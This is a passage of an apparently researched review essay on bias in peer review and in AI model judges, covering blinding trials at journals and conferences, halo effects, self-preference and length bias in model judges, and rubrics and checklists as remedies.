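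People made much the same choices. They preferred the detailed answers 61.6% of the time and the concise ones only 10.8% of the time, choosing the concise ones even less often than GPT-4 did. This is decent evidence that many of the longer answers were better. But people also gave padded reviews higher marks in Goldberg and colleagues' experiment, so the agreement may partly reflect a shared bias.

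One weakness of the decomposition is that entropy measures how much information a text contains, not whether the reader needs it. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the question was whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 500 words, while people chose a shorter one. The theory also fits some judges better than others. Llama 3.3 70B clearly preferred padded answers in Soumik's tests, which a preference for information can't explain.

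It also matters whether the judge is comparing answers or the models that wrote them. Hu and colleagues added a short prompt telling GPT-4 to be detailed, relevant and logical, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 70%. The new answers may have been better, but the model that wrote them had not changed. This is one reason some leaderboards adjust win rates for length.

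### Favouritism or reasonable inference

A laureate's name can raise the ratings of an unchanged manuscript, but it is less clear why reviewers respond to the name. Boudreau argues that blinding trials can't determine the reason. Reviewers may favour eminent people. They may use the author's earlier work to make a sensible guess about quality they can't observe. Or they may read a paper more or less closely depending on who wrote it. Hiding the name prevents all three at once, so a trial measures only their combined effect.

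Boudreau adds that before double-blind review, people saw attention to the author as a strength. Some programmes still work this way on purpose, such as the MacArthur Fellowships, which choose people rather than projects.

The philosopher Heesen (2017), in *When journal editors play favorites*, shows how inference alone can look like favouritism. In his model, an editor cares only about quality and combines a reviewer's score with a prior expectation:

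estimate = *w* × reviewer's score + (1 − *w*) × expected quality

The editor expects a paper by an author she knows to match the average quality of that author's work, and a paper by a stranger to match the average for the whole field. She is less sure of her estimate for a stranger, so she gives the reviewer's score a larger weight *w*.

Suppose the average paper in the field has a quality of 5, and the editor accepts any paper she estimates to be above 6. Suppose also that the variance in quality between authors, the variance between one author's papers, and the variance of reviewers' errors are all equal. Then *w*, the weight on the reviewer's score, is 1/2 for authors the editor knows and 2/3 for strangers. Two authors, whose papers both average 7, submit one paper each, and the reviewer gives each paper a 6. If the editor knows the author, her estimate is (6 + 7)/2 = 6.5, and she accepts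 the paper. If she doesn't know the author, her estimate is (2/3 × 6) + (1/3 × 5) ≈ 5.7, and she rejects it.

Knowing the editor can also hurt an author's chances. An acquaintance whose papers average 4 would need a score above 8, while a stranger needs only 6.5. But Heesen proves that if a journal accepts fewer than half of its submissions, acquaintances do better than strangers overall, even when they are no better as a group. In this example, the editor accepts 20.7% of acquaintances' papers and 19.3% of strangers' papers. The acquaintances' accepted papers are also slightly better, averaging 6.69 against 6.64.

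This gives a way to test for favouritism. Published papers by editors' friends should be worse than other people's if editors lower their standards for friends, but better if editors use what they know to find good papers. Heesen cites three studies that used citations to measure quality, and their results support the second explanation.

The test is weaker than it looks because it compares averages. If an editor's friends are better researchers, their published papers could be better on average even if the editor also accepted a few bad ones out of favoritism. Detecting that favoritism requires looking at the papers near the cutoff, which an average doesn't separate from the rest. Well-connected authors may also attract citations for reasons unrelated to quality.

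The possible halo effect in the finance experiment is harder to explain as inference, because it extended to the figures and tables, which reviewers could see for themselves. Reasonable inference should have its largest effect on things that are hard to check, such as whether the data are sound. So both mechanisms are probably at work, but nobody knows in what proportion. (Whether visible names make reviews better predictors of a paper's later success is a separate question.)

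### Accurate on average, unfair to the author

Even if a cue improves predictions, relying on it can be unfair to individuals. In the first example, 6 of the 30 strong papers were unpolished, so an editor who picks only polished papers would reject all six. Before AI tools, these errors would have fallen mostly on people who wrote in a second language or couldn't pay for an editor.

Heesen makes this objection about names. The stranger whose paper scored a 6 lost to an equally good author with an identical report only because the editor didn't know her. Heesen considers this an epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging someone as a source of knowledge. He therefore supports hiding authors' names from editors as well as reviewers, while accepting that this could lower the average quality of published papers in some fields. He thinks it wouldn't do so in mathematics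 and parts of the humanities.

A reply to Heesen, *On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review*, proposes that editors keep the names and spend more reviewing effort on unfamiliar authors. In the numerical example, if two independent reports on each acquaintance's paper give the error assumed above, three on each stranger's paper are enough to make the acceptance rates equal. This is fair to strangers as a group but can still be unfair to an individual. The editor still rejects the paper by the stranger whose papers average 7, because an average score of 6 from three reviewers raises the editor's estimate of its quality only from 5.7 to 5.75.

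How much this objection matters depends on what the verdict is for. A funder has to predict what a team will do, so the team's past work is relevant. A reviewer who reports that a proof is wrong is making a claim about the proof. The author's reputation may be a reason to check the proof again, but it doesn't belong in the review.

### When a judge should use a cue

A judge should use a cue if it is more common in strong work than in weak work today, if it adds something the judge can't learn by reading the work, and if the verdict is meant to be a prediction. The benefit must also be large enough to justify the errors the cue causes, especially if those errors repeatedly affect the same people.

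By this standard, a model judge scoring a paper's soundness should ignore formatting, fluency and the author's name. It should give an answer credit for extra relevant content, but not for length. A funder can reasonably consider an author's record when judging whether a team can carry out a project.

Polish is evidence of quality only if it still predicts quality today, and that requirement is hard to meet because the use of AI in writing papers has grown quickly. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that the share of biomedical papers with AI help rose from 19% in 2023 to 77% in 2025. A judge that learned the value of polish from papers published before 2023 could be badly wrong about it now.

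Using a cue also changes how informative it is. Polish was evidence of quality partly because it took time and skill, which careless authors were less likely to put in. Once authors know that judges reward polish and a tool can supply it in seconds, nearly everyone adds it. Authors with weak papers have the most to gain, because they can't win on substance. As polish becomes common in weak papers, the ratio of its frequency in strong papers to its frequency in weak ones falls towards 1, making it less useful as evidence.

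This happens faster with model judges because training can directly optimise answers for their scores. Hu and colleagues gave ten widely used reward models concise, ordinary and detailed answers, and all ten scored the detailed ones highest on average. Training on preferences also lengthens answers. The Tülu 2 70B model's average answer grew from 184 words to 267 after a common form of preference training.

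Reputation is harder to fake than polish, but parts of it are getting easier to build too. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who began using AI posted 36% to 60% more preprints, depending on the repository. A long publication list is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be of how much work its author has done.

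## Whether hiding authors and neutralising style removes the bias

Journals and conferences have run randomised trials of hiding authors' names since the 1980s. In newer experiments, researchers have hidden names from model judges and tried to neutralise style.

### Trials at journals

Between 1987 and 1989, the economist Rebecca Blank ran one of the first large trials of hiding authors' names from referees, using nearly 1,500 manuscripts at the *American Economic Review*. Manuscripts with odd submission numbers went to referees without names, and the rest went with names as usual. The journal accepted 10.6% of the anonymous manuscripts and 14.1% of the named ones.

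Hiding authors' names cut acceptances by a quarter, but a general drop doesn't show that prestige bias was removed. The drop was largest for authors at departments ranked 6 to 50 and for those outside academia or abroad, though these estimates are imprecise. Hiding names made little difference to authors at the top five departments, or to those at small colleges and low-ranked universities. If referees had simply favoured the most famous departments, those departments should have lost the most. Perhaps they lost little because referees recognised their work anyway. Referees correctly guessed the author about 46% of the time, and did particularly well with well-known authors.

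Fox and colleagues (2023) also found lower scores under double-blind review in a trial at *Functional Ecology*. The drop was largest for authors from rich countries with high English proficiency, which looks more like the loss of an unearned advantage.

McNutt, Evans and colleagues (1990), in *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, tested whether reviewers write better reports when they can't see the authors' names. They sent each of 127 manuscripts to two reviewers, with the names taped over on one copy. Editors who didn't know which reviewer was blinded gave the blinded reports an average of 3.5 out of 5 and the others 3.1. Blinded reviewers marked the methods more harshly, but their recommendations were no different, and the manuscripts' authors noticed no difference in the reports. Two trials published in 1998 found differences in report quality of only about a tenth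 of a point, so the true gain is probably small.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) used a better measure of accuracy. They took a paper that the *BMJ* had recently accepted, planted eight errors in it and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 returned a report. Reviewers mentioned about two of the eight errors on average, whether or not they could see the authors' names. But reviewers who couldn't see the names were less likely to recommend rejection (odds ratio 0.5, 95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.0). If half of the reviewers who saw the names had recommended rejection, that ratio would mean that a third of the others did.

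Blinding made reviewers more lenient at the *BMJ* and harsher at the *American Economic Review*. The *BMJ* result comes from a single paper, and its authors' names may have counted against them. The result still gives some reason to doubt that blinding improves verdicts, because a paper with eight planted errors arguably deserved rejection.

### The same paper with and without names

A conference can show the same paper to some reviewers with names and to others without. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, did this at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups and assigned each of 500 papers two reviewers who could see the authors and two who couldn't. They then modelled the chance that a reviewer who saw the names would give a positive score:

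log odds = −1.83 + 0.80 × quality + 0.49 × famous author + 0.46 × top university + 0.74 × top company + other terms

Quality is the average verdict of the two blind reviewers, in standard deviations, and each of the next three terms is 1 if it applies to the paper and 0 if not. The coefficients mean that a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive score by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. These effects would raise a 20% chance of a positive score to 29%, 28% and 34% respectively. Seeing the names changed which papers did well, but the average score was about the same in both groups.

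These numbers are probably too high. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) showed that this kind of test can find a bias that isn't there half the time or more, even when it is designed to have a false alarm rate of 5%. This happens when famous authors really do write better papers and the blind reviewers measure quality poorly. At this conference, two blind reviewers' verdicts on the same paper correlated at only 0.38. By a standard formula, the reliability of their average is 2 × 0.38 / 1.38 = 0.55. The model therefore adjusts for only part of the real difference in quality, and the rest inflates the estimated effect of fame.

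By a rough calculation, with a reliability of 0.55, a real quality gap of *d* standard deviations produces a false fame effect of about (0.45/0.55)*d*. The reported effect of a famous author was equivalent to 0.61 standard deviations of quality, so a real gap of about 0.75 standard deviations would explain all of it. The company effect would need a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations. Gaps that large seem unlikely, but smaller ones could easily explain part of the results.

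Seeing authors' names also influenced which papers reviewers chose to read. Reviewers who saw names asked for 19.9 papers on average, against 24.9 for blind reviewers, and favoured papers from top universities and companies. Tomkins and colleagues point out that the two groups may therefore have received a given paper for different reasons.

Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, ran a similar experiment at a conference on judgment and decision making. In it, 112 reviewers rated 530 abstracts of 600 words, and every abstract had at least three ratings with names and three without. When reviewers could see the names, an abstract's score rose by about 0.19 SD for each step up in its coauthors' average seniority. Hiding the names largely removed this advantage. Reviewers who saw names also scored abstracts with Asian first authors about 0.17 SD lower.

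Visible names did not always favour more privileged authors. They helped first authors who were still PhD students, and male first authors scored slightly higher under both systems, with a larger gap under the blind one. Noise also affected scores more than blinding did. The two systems agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions, and scores were about as inconsistent within each system as between them.

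Seeing the names didn't help reviewers predict which work would do well. Observers attended the 108 accepted talks and recorded their quality, audience size and number of questions. Neither the scores given with names visible nor those given with names hidden predicted any of these, but this is weak evidence because only highly rated submissions became talks, so their scores had little room to vary. Pleskac and colleagues also checked whether each of the 530 submissions was eventually published, which is a better test. Both sets of scores predicted publication about equally well.

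### Fairer, but not clearly more accurate

Blinding usually makes peer review fairer. It reduced the advantage of seniority in the decision-making trial and probably that of fame and affiliation in the web search trial. *The present and future of peer review* cites a similar result for medical conference abstracts, where reviewers who could see the names favoured prestigious institutions. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) analysed 5,027 submissions to ICLR, the machine learning conference, and found that the most prestigious authors' scores fell after it began hiding names in 2018.

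But blinding works only on reviewers who can't guess the author. In the *BMJ* trial, 26% of the blinded reviewers named the authors correctly. If a correct guess biases a reviewer as much as a printed name, blinding removed about three quarters of the bias there, and only about half at the *American Economic Review*. The remaining bias favours well-known authors, because reviewers are more likely to recognise their work. If 80% of reviewers recognised the work of a laureate like the one in the finance experiment, he would keep 80% of the advantage his name gives him over an unknown author. The American Economic Association gave up double-blind review in 2011, saying that authors were hard to keep anonymous and that reviewers lost information.

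There is less evidence on accuracy, and it mostly shows no difference. Blinded reviewers at the *BMJ* found no more errors than unblinded ones, and blind scores predicted later publication about as well as unblinded scores. Uchida's experiment on 657 conference submissions had a similar result. The most favourable evidence is from ICLR, where papers rejected under single-blind review were later cited more than those rejected under double-blind review, which suggests that double-blind reviewers were better at identifying weak papers. However, the comparison is between different years, so the submissions may have changed too.

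Hiding names can even make reviews less reliable. Information Matters (2022), in *does double blind peer review reduce bias*, reports that ICLR's reviewers disagreed more about the same paper after the conference hid the names. This is what one would expect if hiding them removed a shared liking for famous authors, because reviewers would be left with their separate opinions of the paper.

These results support blinding because it makes review fairer without measurably reducing accuracy. That is enough to justify it for finished papers, where the reviewer doesn't have to judge the author's record.

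### Whether a model can guess the author

Visible author names are easy to hide from a model judge, and they can be hidden completely. In *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences*, Boos (2026) proposes a program that deletes names, affiliations, acknowledgements and email addresses, clears the file's metadata and replaces self-citations with a generic marker. It would send phrases such as "in our previous work" to an editor, because software can't reliably remove them without damaging the content. The paper proposes this design without testing it, but nothing in it is technically difficult.

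The harder problem is that a model may infer the author from the research. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) asked models to identify a paper's author from its title and abstract. The five candidates were one real author and four experts in related areas. The papers appeared after the models' training, so the models couldn't have memorised who wrote them. Qwen2.5 72B picked the right author 42% of the time, compared with 11% for 20 human researchers.

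The model did about twice as well as random guessing, which would pick the right name out of five 20% of the time. Gloire and Mitra describe the result as a nearly fourfold improvement over the researchers, but that overstates the model's ability. The researchers did worse than chance, which suggests a problem with the human test, so chance is the better comparison.

Its success also depended on the other four names. Gloire and Mitra measured this with a shortlist, the smallest set of names that together held half of the model's confidence:

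| Other candidates | Average shortlist | Author on the shortlist | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers from unrelated fields | 1.82 names | 84% | 36% |
| Related experts from Semantic Scholar, a research database | 1.95 names | 62% | 39% |
| Closer matches from OpenAlex, another database | 2.78 names | 51% | 56% |

The last column is the length of the shortlist divided by five. Against the closest competitors, the model did no better than random selection. It seems to have matched people by topic more than by their way of thinking, which fails when five people work on the same topic.

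The threat to blinding could still grow, because Gloire and Mitra tested older open models, and newer ones probably contain more information about who works on what. A judge may also have memorised a paper from its training data. But the experiment had the models name an author from a list, so it doesn't show that a model judge makes such guesses unprompted, or that a guess would affect its score.

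### Hiding which model wrote an answer

For chatbot answers, the author is another model. Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, had 12 models write 420 questions, answer all of them and score one another's answers from 1 to 10. The models judged every answer under three conditions:

1. Names visible, answers in random order.
2. Names hidden, answers in a fixed order.
3. Names hidden, answers in random order.

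Comparing the first condition with the third isolates the effect of names. Showing names raised some models' scores and lowered others', so names gave no general bonus. Comparing the second with the third was meant to show the effect of order. The model whose answer always came first gained 0.39 points, while the biggest loss in any later position was 0.16. But each position always held the same model's answers, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of position from the effect of the model.

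Hiding names didn't remove self-preference. Even in the third condition, most models gave their own answers higher scores than the other models gave them. They may have recognised their own style or preferred it without recognising it. Some may also be lenient, and a model that scores every answer generously would show the same gap.

Leaving out each model's score for itself seems to be a better remedy. On TruthfulQA, a test with known answers, the scores models received from other models had a 0.90 correlation with their accuracy, compared with 0.54 for the scores they gave themselves. But Margalit and colleagues ran this check only with names hidden and the order randomised, so it doesn't show whether hiding names made the judges more accurate.

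Removing an author's name does not change the style of the text, because every hedge, heading and bullet point remains. The ICLR papers were already anonymous when model reviewers penalised their hedging.

### Rewriting the text

Changing a few words can weaken self-preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and explain their choices. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's, in pairs where exactly one was right. Cases where the judge's own answer was wrong are of interest because choosing that answer again is a clear mistake.

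Mahbub and Feng had a separate model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms before the judging. This reduced the bias but did not remove it. When the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, Mistral Small's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, and Kimi K2's from 28.8% to 32.2%. Human annotators saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers. Across all cases, including those where the judge's own answer was right, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell slightly for the other three.

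They then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the judge rewrite the competing answer in its own words. Self-preference went up instead of down. They attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agreed with once the styles matched.

In these cases the judge chose the answer it assessed as correct, as it is supposed to, but its assessment was wrong. This is arguably an error rather than a bias. Removing style can stop it from influencing the judge's choice, but can't correct this kind of error.

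Style still affected these models' choices. In another test, Mahbub and Feng attached an explanation written by the judge to the competitor's correct choice, and the three stronger models became more likely to pick that choice.

*Beyond the Surface* had better results from a full rewrite, perhaps because the rewrite wasn't in the judge's own style. Putting answers into a humorous style lowered the self-preference score of Qwen2.5 7B from 8.4% to 5.9%. For Llama 3.1 70B, a style the paper calls "attractive" lowered it from 3.3% to 1.4%. Across the four models with published figures, rewriting removed between 30% and about 60% of the bias. A humorous style isn't neutral, so rewriting probably helped because the judge's answers no longer sounded like the judge.

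### Warning the judge about style

A gentler approach is to leave the text unchanged and give the judge a note about the text's style. Ji and colleagues built a tool called SciStyleExtractor that does this for research ideas. It is a small language model that reads an idea and writes a note describing the type of style, how far it departs from neutral, and how to avoid bias. For a wordy idea, the note might include an instruction not to reward elaboration. The judge then scores the original text with the note beside it.

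To train the tool, Ji and colleagues ran the same judge twice on each idea, once with an ideal note and once with the tool's own note. They adjusted the tool, but not the judge, until the judge's scores in the two cases were as similar as possible.

These are the averages for four general-purpose judges. The Style Bias Index is the average change in score when only the style changes, so lower is better.

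| What the judge received | Style Bias Index | Stronger idea scored higher | Stronger idea scored higher when style favoured the weaker one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea alone | 0.566 | 50.4% | 55.4% |
| A prompt to think about style | 0.581 | 55.1% | 57.1% |
| Notes from a large general model | 0.999 | 56.0% | 85.3% |
| Notes from SciStyleExtractor | 0.501 | 75.9% | 89.9% |

The tool greatly improved the judges' ability to recognise the stronger idea, but it lowered the style index by only 11% on average. That average is misleading because the index did not fall for every judge. It fell from 0.64 to 0.38 for Qwen3.5-4B and from 0.98 to 0.62 for Llama 3.1 8B. It rose for the two larger judges, which had been the least affected by style. Qwen3.5-27B went from 0.28 to 0.51 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.37 to 0.49.

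One possible reason is that the notes made those judges use more of the scale, which would reduce ties and raise both the style index and the share of stronger ideas that scored higher. The notes from the large general model seem to have overcorrected by making judges penalise impressive style instead of ignoring it.

The improvement in recognising substance also calls for caution. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the tool classifies a feature of the text as style or substance. If its output shows the judge that an idea is wordily expressed rather than hollow, the tool is doing some of the judging. That may be useful in practice, but it isn't the same as removing the influence of style.

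The tool also couldn't fix a judge that barely distinguished between ideas without it. Even with the notes, OpenReviewer scored the stronger idea higher in only 2% of pairs when it could consult a fixed set of papers from the idea's field.

### What neutral text costs

Rewriting every text in plain language would hide style more thoroughly than a warning would, but it may also remove some of the content. Human annotators checked 40 of Ji and colleagues' plain rewrites and found that 38 (95%) kept the scientific substance. With such a small sample, the true failure rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%.

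Those were short ideas, and a full paper gives a rewrite many more chances to introduce errors. If a rewrite has an independent 99% chance of preserving each of a paper's 50 claims, it will preserve all 50 only about 60% of the time. The new errors might well be worse than the style bias a conference was trying to remove.

Expressed confidence is the hardest part of style to neutralise, because a hedge is often part of the claim. To decide whether to keep the "may" in a sentence about a drug, a rewriting model would have to judge how well the evidence supports the claim, which is the reviewer's job.

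The rewritten text has the style of the model that rewrote it. When a judge compares two papers rewritten by the same model, any bias toward that style should help both equally. The bias matters more when the judge scores each paper and the conference applies a fixed cutoff, because all the scores may shift. A paper written with the same model might also lose less in the rewrite, because less would need to change.

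A rewriting model may also improve the work. Reber and colleagues found that models fix typos when told to change only the sentiment, and a model that fixes typos may well tidy a muddled argument too. That would help someone with a good idea and poor English, but it would also hide real confusion in the reasoning, and the judge would grade the repaired version.

Neutralising style makes no sense for some tasks. A poem rewritten in plain prose is no longer the same poem, and a leaflet for patients is good partly because patients can follow it. Even the scoring instructions in *Agents-as-Peers*, which put correctness first, included clarity as a consideration.

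When content and style both matter, the plain and original versions can be scored separately. This doubles the reading, which is manageable for a model. If self-preference is the only worry, replacing two words with synonyms is safer than a full rewrite, but it leaves formatting, length and most hedges unchanged.

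## Whether rubrics, checklists and structured scores help

Writing style is hard to hide from a judge who has to read the text. Another approach is to leave the text unchanged and ask the judge narrower questions, such as whether a paper reports its sample size or how sound its methods are on a scale from 1 to 5. A judge who has to check particular things should have less room to reward polished writing.

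### Three devices

People use the word "rubric" for several devices that can fail in different ways:

- A checklist contains items that a judge can verify, usually with a yes or no. An example is "Does the paper report how many participants dropped out?"
- A rubric with scaled criteria asks for a degree, such as the soundness of the methods from 1 to 5, and usually describes each level.
- A scoring rule turns the answers into a verdict, for example by averaging them.

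In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish a single "holistic" judgement from "analytic" criteria, which are scored on a scale, and "atomic" items, which are answered yes or no.

Many systems use a rubric without a scoring rule. Adding a rule makes the weight of each criterion explicit. If soundness counts for 50% of the total, novelty for 30% and clarity for 20%, a paper with scores of 4, 3 and 5 gets 2.0 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 3.9. The rule also limits how much clarity can affect the total, since raising its score from 1 to 5 adds only 0.8 points.

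### The halo effect

That limit works only if a judge's liking for the prose affects only the clarity score. The psychologist Edward Thorndike gave the halo effect its name in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their subordinates' intelligence, physique, leadership and character were too closely correlated to be separate judgements. Each officer's general impression of a subordinate had influenced all the ratings.

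A simple model shows why this matters for rubrics:

score on a criterion = merit on that criterion + halo + error

Averaging scores on several criteria reduces their errors if those errors are independent, but it doesn't reduce a halo effect that raises every score equally. If fluent prose adds 0.5 points to clarity alone, the average of five criteria rises by 0.1. If it adds 0.5 points to all five, the average rises by the full 0.5, and the rubric has recorded the same impression in more detail without reducing the bias.

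Careful researchers may well both write clearly and run good experiments, so correlated scores don't prove a halo effect. To test for one, an experiment has to change one thing and see which scores change. In such tests, model judges only sometimes score each criterion separately. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found, for example, that native-sounding English raised some models' clarity marks but not their overall ratings, while confident wording raised marks for evidence and soundness too. A rubric may therefore keep one style cue from affecting unrelated scores but not another.

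### Giving human reviewers a checklist

The longest-running tests of checklists come from medical journals, which use reporting guidelines that list what a paper should report. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) compared the effects of a checklist and an additional reviewer by randomly dividing manuscripts at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* into four groups. The first group had the usual two clinical reviewers. In the second, those reviewers also received a reporting guideline. The third added a statistician as a reviewer, and the fourth added both the guideline and the statistician.

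Two evaluators who didn't know which group each paper was in scored 115 papers before and after review on 36 items, for a total of 36 to 180 points. Papers improved by 0.9 points more with the guideline (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 2.1) and by 5.5 points more with the statistician (4.3 to 6.7). The guideline significantly improved two of the 36 items and worsened two others, which is close to what chance would produce in 36 tests.

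Adding a statistician also raised papers' scores for organisation and style. The statisticians may have given good advice about presentation, or papers with better statistics may have looked better organised to the evaluators, a halo effect from substance to style.

The guideline may have failed because reviewers didn't use it. The letter offered a choice of several documents, and nobody asked the reviewers whether they had opened one. In 2011, Cobo and a partly different team published a second trial at the same journal, covering 92 manuscripts. To make sure the guidelines were used, they had a senior statistician apply them. According to a digest from the European Association of Science Editors, *Effect of using report guidelines during peer review on final manuscript quality* (2011), these additional reviews moderately improved the manuscripts. But the treated papers got an extra expert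 as well as a checklist, and the earlier trial had shown that an extra expert helps.

Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled the checklist results from both trials. They estimated a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.61, and concluded that checklists did not improve manuscripts. That conclusion is too strong, because the interval includes a gain as large as their estimate for adding a statistician (0.58). With data on only 152 manuscripts, nobody could tell in 2016 whether checklists helped.

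A much larger pair of trials has since made a fairly convincing case against simple reminders. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes the trials, which involved seven journals, including *The BMJ* and *PLOS ONE*. One trial covered the results of randomised medical trials, and the other covered plans for such trials. For half of the manuscripts, the journal emailed reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often report badly, with a short explanation of each, and asked them to check for these items and request any that were missing.

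| Published articles | Items adequately reported, with reminder | Without reminder | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 243 articles on trial results | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| 178 trial plans | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |

Even at the most optimistic end of these intervals, the gain is less than one item in ten. More than half of the items in the trial plans were still inadequate, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

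Speich and colleagues measured the published article. An email to a reviewer can improve that article only if the reviewer reads the email, notices the omission and asks for a correction, and the author then makes the correction. If each of these four steps happens 60% of the time, only 13% of omissions get fixed. So the result doesn't show that reviewers can't use a checklist.

A checklist did better when researchers measured detection directly. *Medicina Clínica*'s reviewers could ignore the letter, but in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior researchers assessed reports of randomised trials with COBPeer, an online tool built around a reporting guideline. They detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. The comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the training, but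 it suggests that checklists work best when reviewers are specifically assigned to fill them in.

A model can fill in every item on every paper, so the problem of human reviewers leaving emails unread mostly disappears. The trials offer much less guidance on style bias, because none of them measured it. As Bruce and colleagues point out, the scale in the Spanish trials rates the report and not the research behind it, so a paper can score well by reporting a bad experiment completely.

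### Structured questions and unscored reputations

Journals have also tried asking reviewers to answer the same questions about every paper. In *Structured peer review* (2024), Mario Malički and Bahar Mehmani studied a pilot at the publisher Elsevier that gave reviewers nine questions, on topics such as methods, statistics and interpretation. They analysed 107 manuscripts from 23 journals, with two reviews per manuscript. The reviewers made exactly the same recommendation for 41% of the manuscripts, compared with 31% at those journals in earlier years.

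The increase is encouraging, but the pilot had no randomised control group, and other things may have changed at the journals. Greater agreement also means only that reviews became more reliable, not necessarily more accurate. Reviewers agreed most about a paper's flow and structure (72%) and least about whether the statistics were appropriate (52%) and whether the data supported the interpretation (53%). If the pilot's questions led two reviewers to the same verdict, shared views about presentation may have been part of the reason.

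A funder can try to limit prestige bias by changing which criteria reviewers score. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) used to have reviewers score five criteria, including the investigators and their environment. It replaced these with three factors for most research grants with deadlines on or after 25 January 2025. Reviewers still give one score for the importance of the research and another for its rigour and feasibility. They no longer score expertise and resources, but only judge whether these are sufficient for the project and explain any gaps.

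This seems a sensible way to treat reputation. A team needs enough skill to carry out the work, but a famous laboratory shouldn't get extra points for exceeding that level. The weakness is that reviewers still see the names and choose the overall impact score themselves, taking all three factors into account. NIH doesn't calculate that score from the other two. A reviewer impressed by a famous applicant can therefore give a better overall score, or a better score for rigour, without scoring the applicant directly.

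The effect of NIH's new framework will be hard to measure because NIH introduced it for everyone at once instead of randomly assigning applications to the old and new forms. If less famous institutions do better after 2025, the cause could be the framework, a change in budgets, or a change in who applied. A controlled test would give the same applications to reviewers using the old form and reviewers using the new one.

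### Learning one rule for everyone

Reviewers can agree on how a paper scores on every criterion and still disagree about whether to accept it. Ritesh Noothigattu, Nihar Shah and Ariel Procaccia studied this problem in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2021). One reviewer may reject a highly original paper because its experiments are thin, while most of the field would accept it. Whether the paper gets in then depends on which reviewer it is assigned to.

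Their remedy is to learn a common rule from the reviews themselves. Each review contains a set of criterion scores and an overall score. The method looks for a function *f* that turns the criterion scores into an overall score and makes this total as small as possible:

sum over all reviews of |reviewer's overall score − f(criterion scores)|

The function *f* can take any shape as long as a higher score on a criterion never lowers the result. A conference can then replace each reviewer's overall score with the score *f* gives for that reviewer's criterion scores.

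Suppose three reviewers give a paper identical criterion scores but overall scores of 8, 8 and 3. For these reviews alone, the total absolute difference is smallest when *f* equals 8, the median. If the third reviewer lowers the 3 to a 1 to pull the result down, the median stays at 8, whereas the mean falls from 6.3 to 5.7. This is one reason for using absolute differences. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, within a family of ways to add up the errors, only this one meets three conditions. Roughly, it follows the reviewers when they are unanimous, it never favours a clearly worse paper, and reviewers can't gain by misreporting their opinions.

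They applied the method to more than 9,000 reviews from a large AI conference in 2017. Technical quality and significance had the most influence on the learned overall score. Terrible writing lowered a paper's score and excellent writing raised it, but differences in between had little effect.

A developer could do the same with a model judge's criterion scores. This would make different judges weigh the criteria the same way, but the rule would reproduce whatever the original reviewers collectively valued, including any excessive credit for good prose. The rule also can't remove a halo effect already present in the criterion scores.

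### What happened when model judges got a rubric

Soumik ran the most useful comparison of remedies for model judges. Five models judged the same 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, which had known human preferences. In the rubric condition, the judge scored both answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. A second condition required step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, and a third used the order-swapping fix, which records a tie when the two orders give conflicting verdicts. The combined condition put the rubric and the reasoning in one prompt and added the swap. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human preferences.

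| Judge | No remedy | Rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | Order swap | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 58.8% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 66.5% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% |

The rubric alone changed agreement by between −1.0 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of these changes was significant. The study could reliably detect only effects of about 4 to 5 points or more, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit. Combining the rubric with the reasoning and the swap raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude, 7.5 for Gemini Flash and 4.5 for Llama. But no condition combined the reasoning and the swap without the rubric, so we can't tell how much, if anything, the rubric contributed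 to these gains.

Some of the improvement may come from judges calling more ties. People called 24% of the pairs ties, so a judge that never calls one can't agree with them more than 76% of the time. Gemini Flash called ties in 4% of cases without a remedy and 16% with the combined remedy. More ties can't explain Claude's gain, because its share of ties fell from 24% to 12%.

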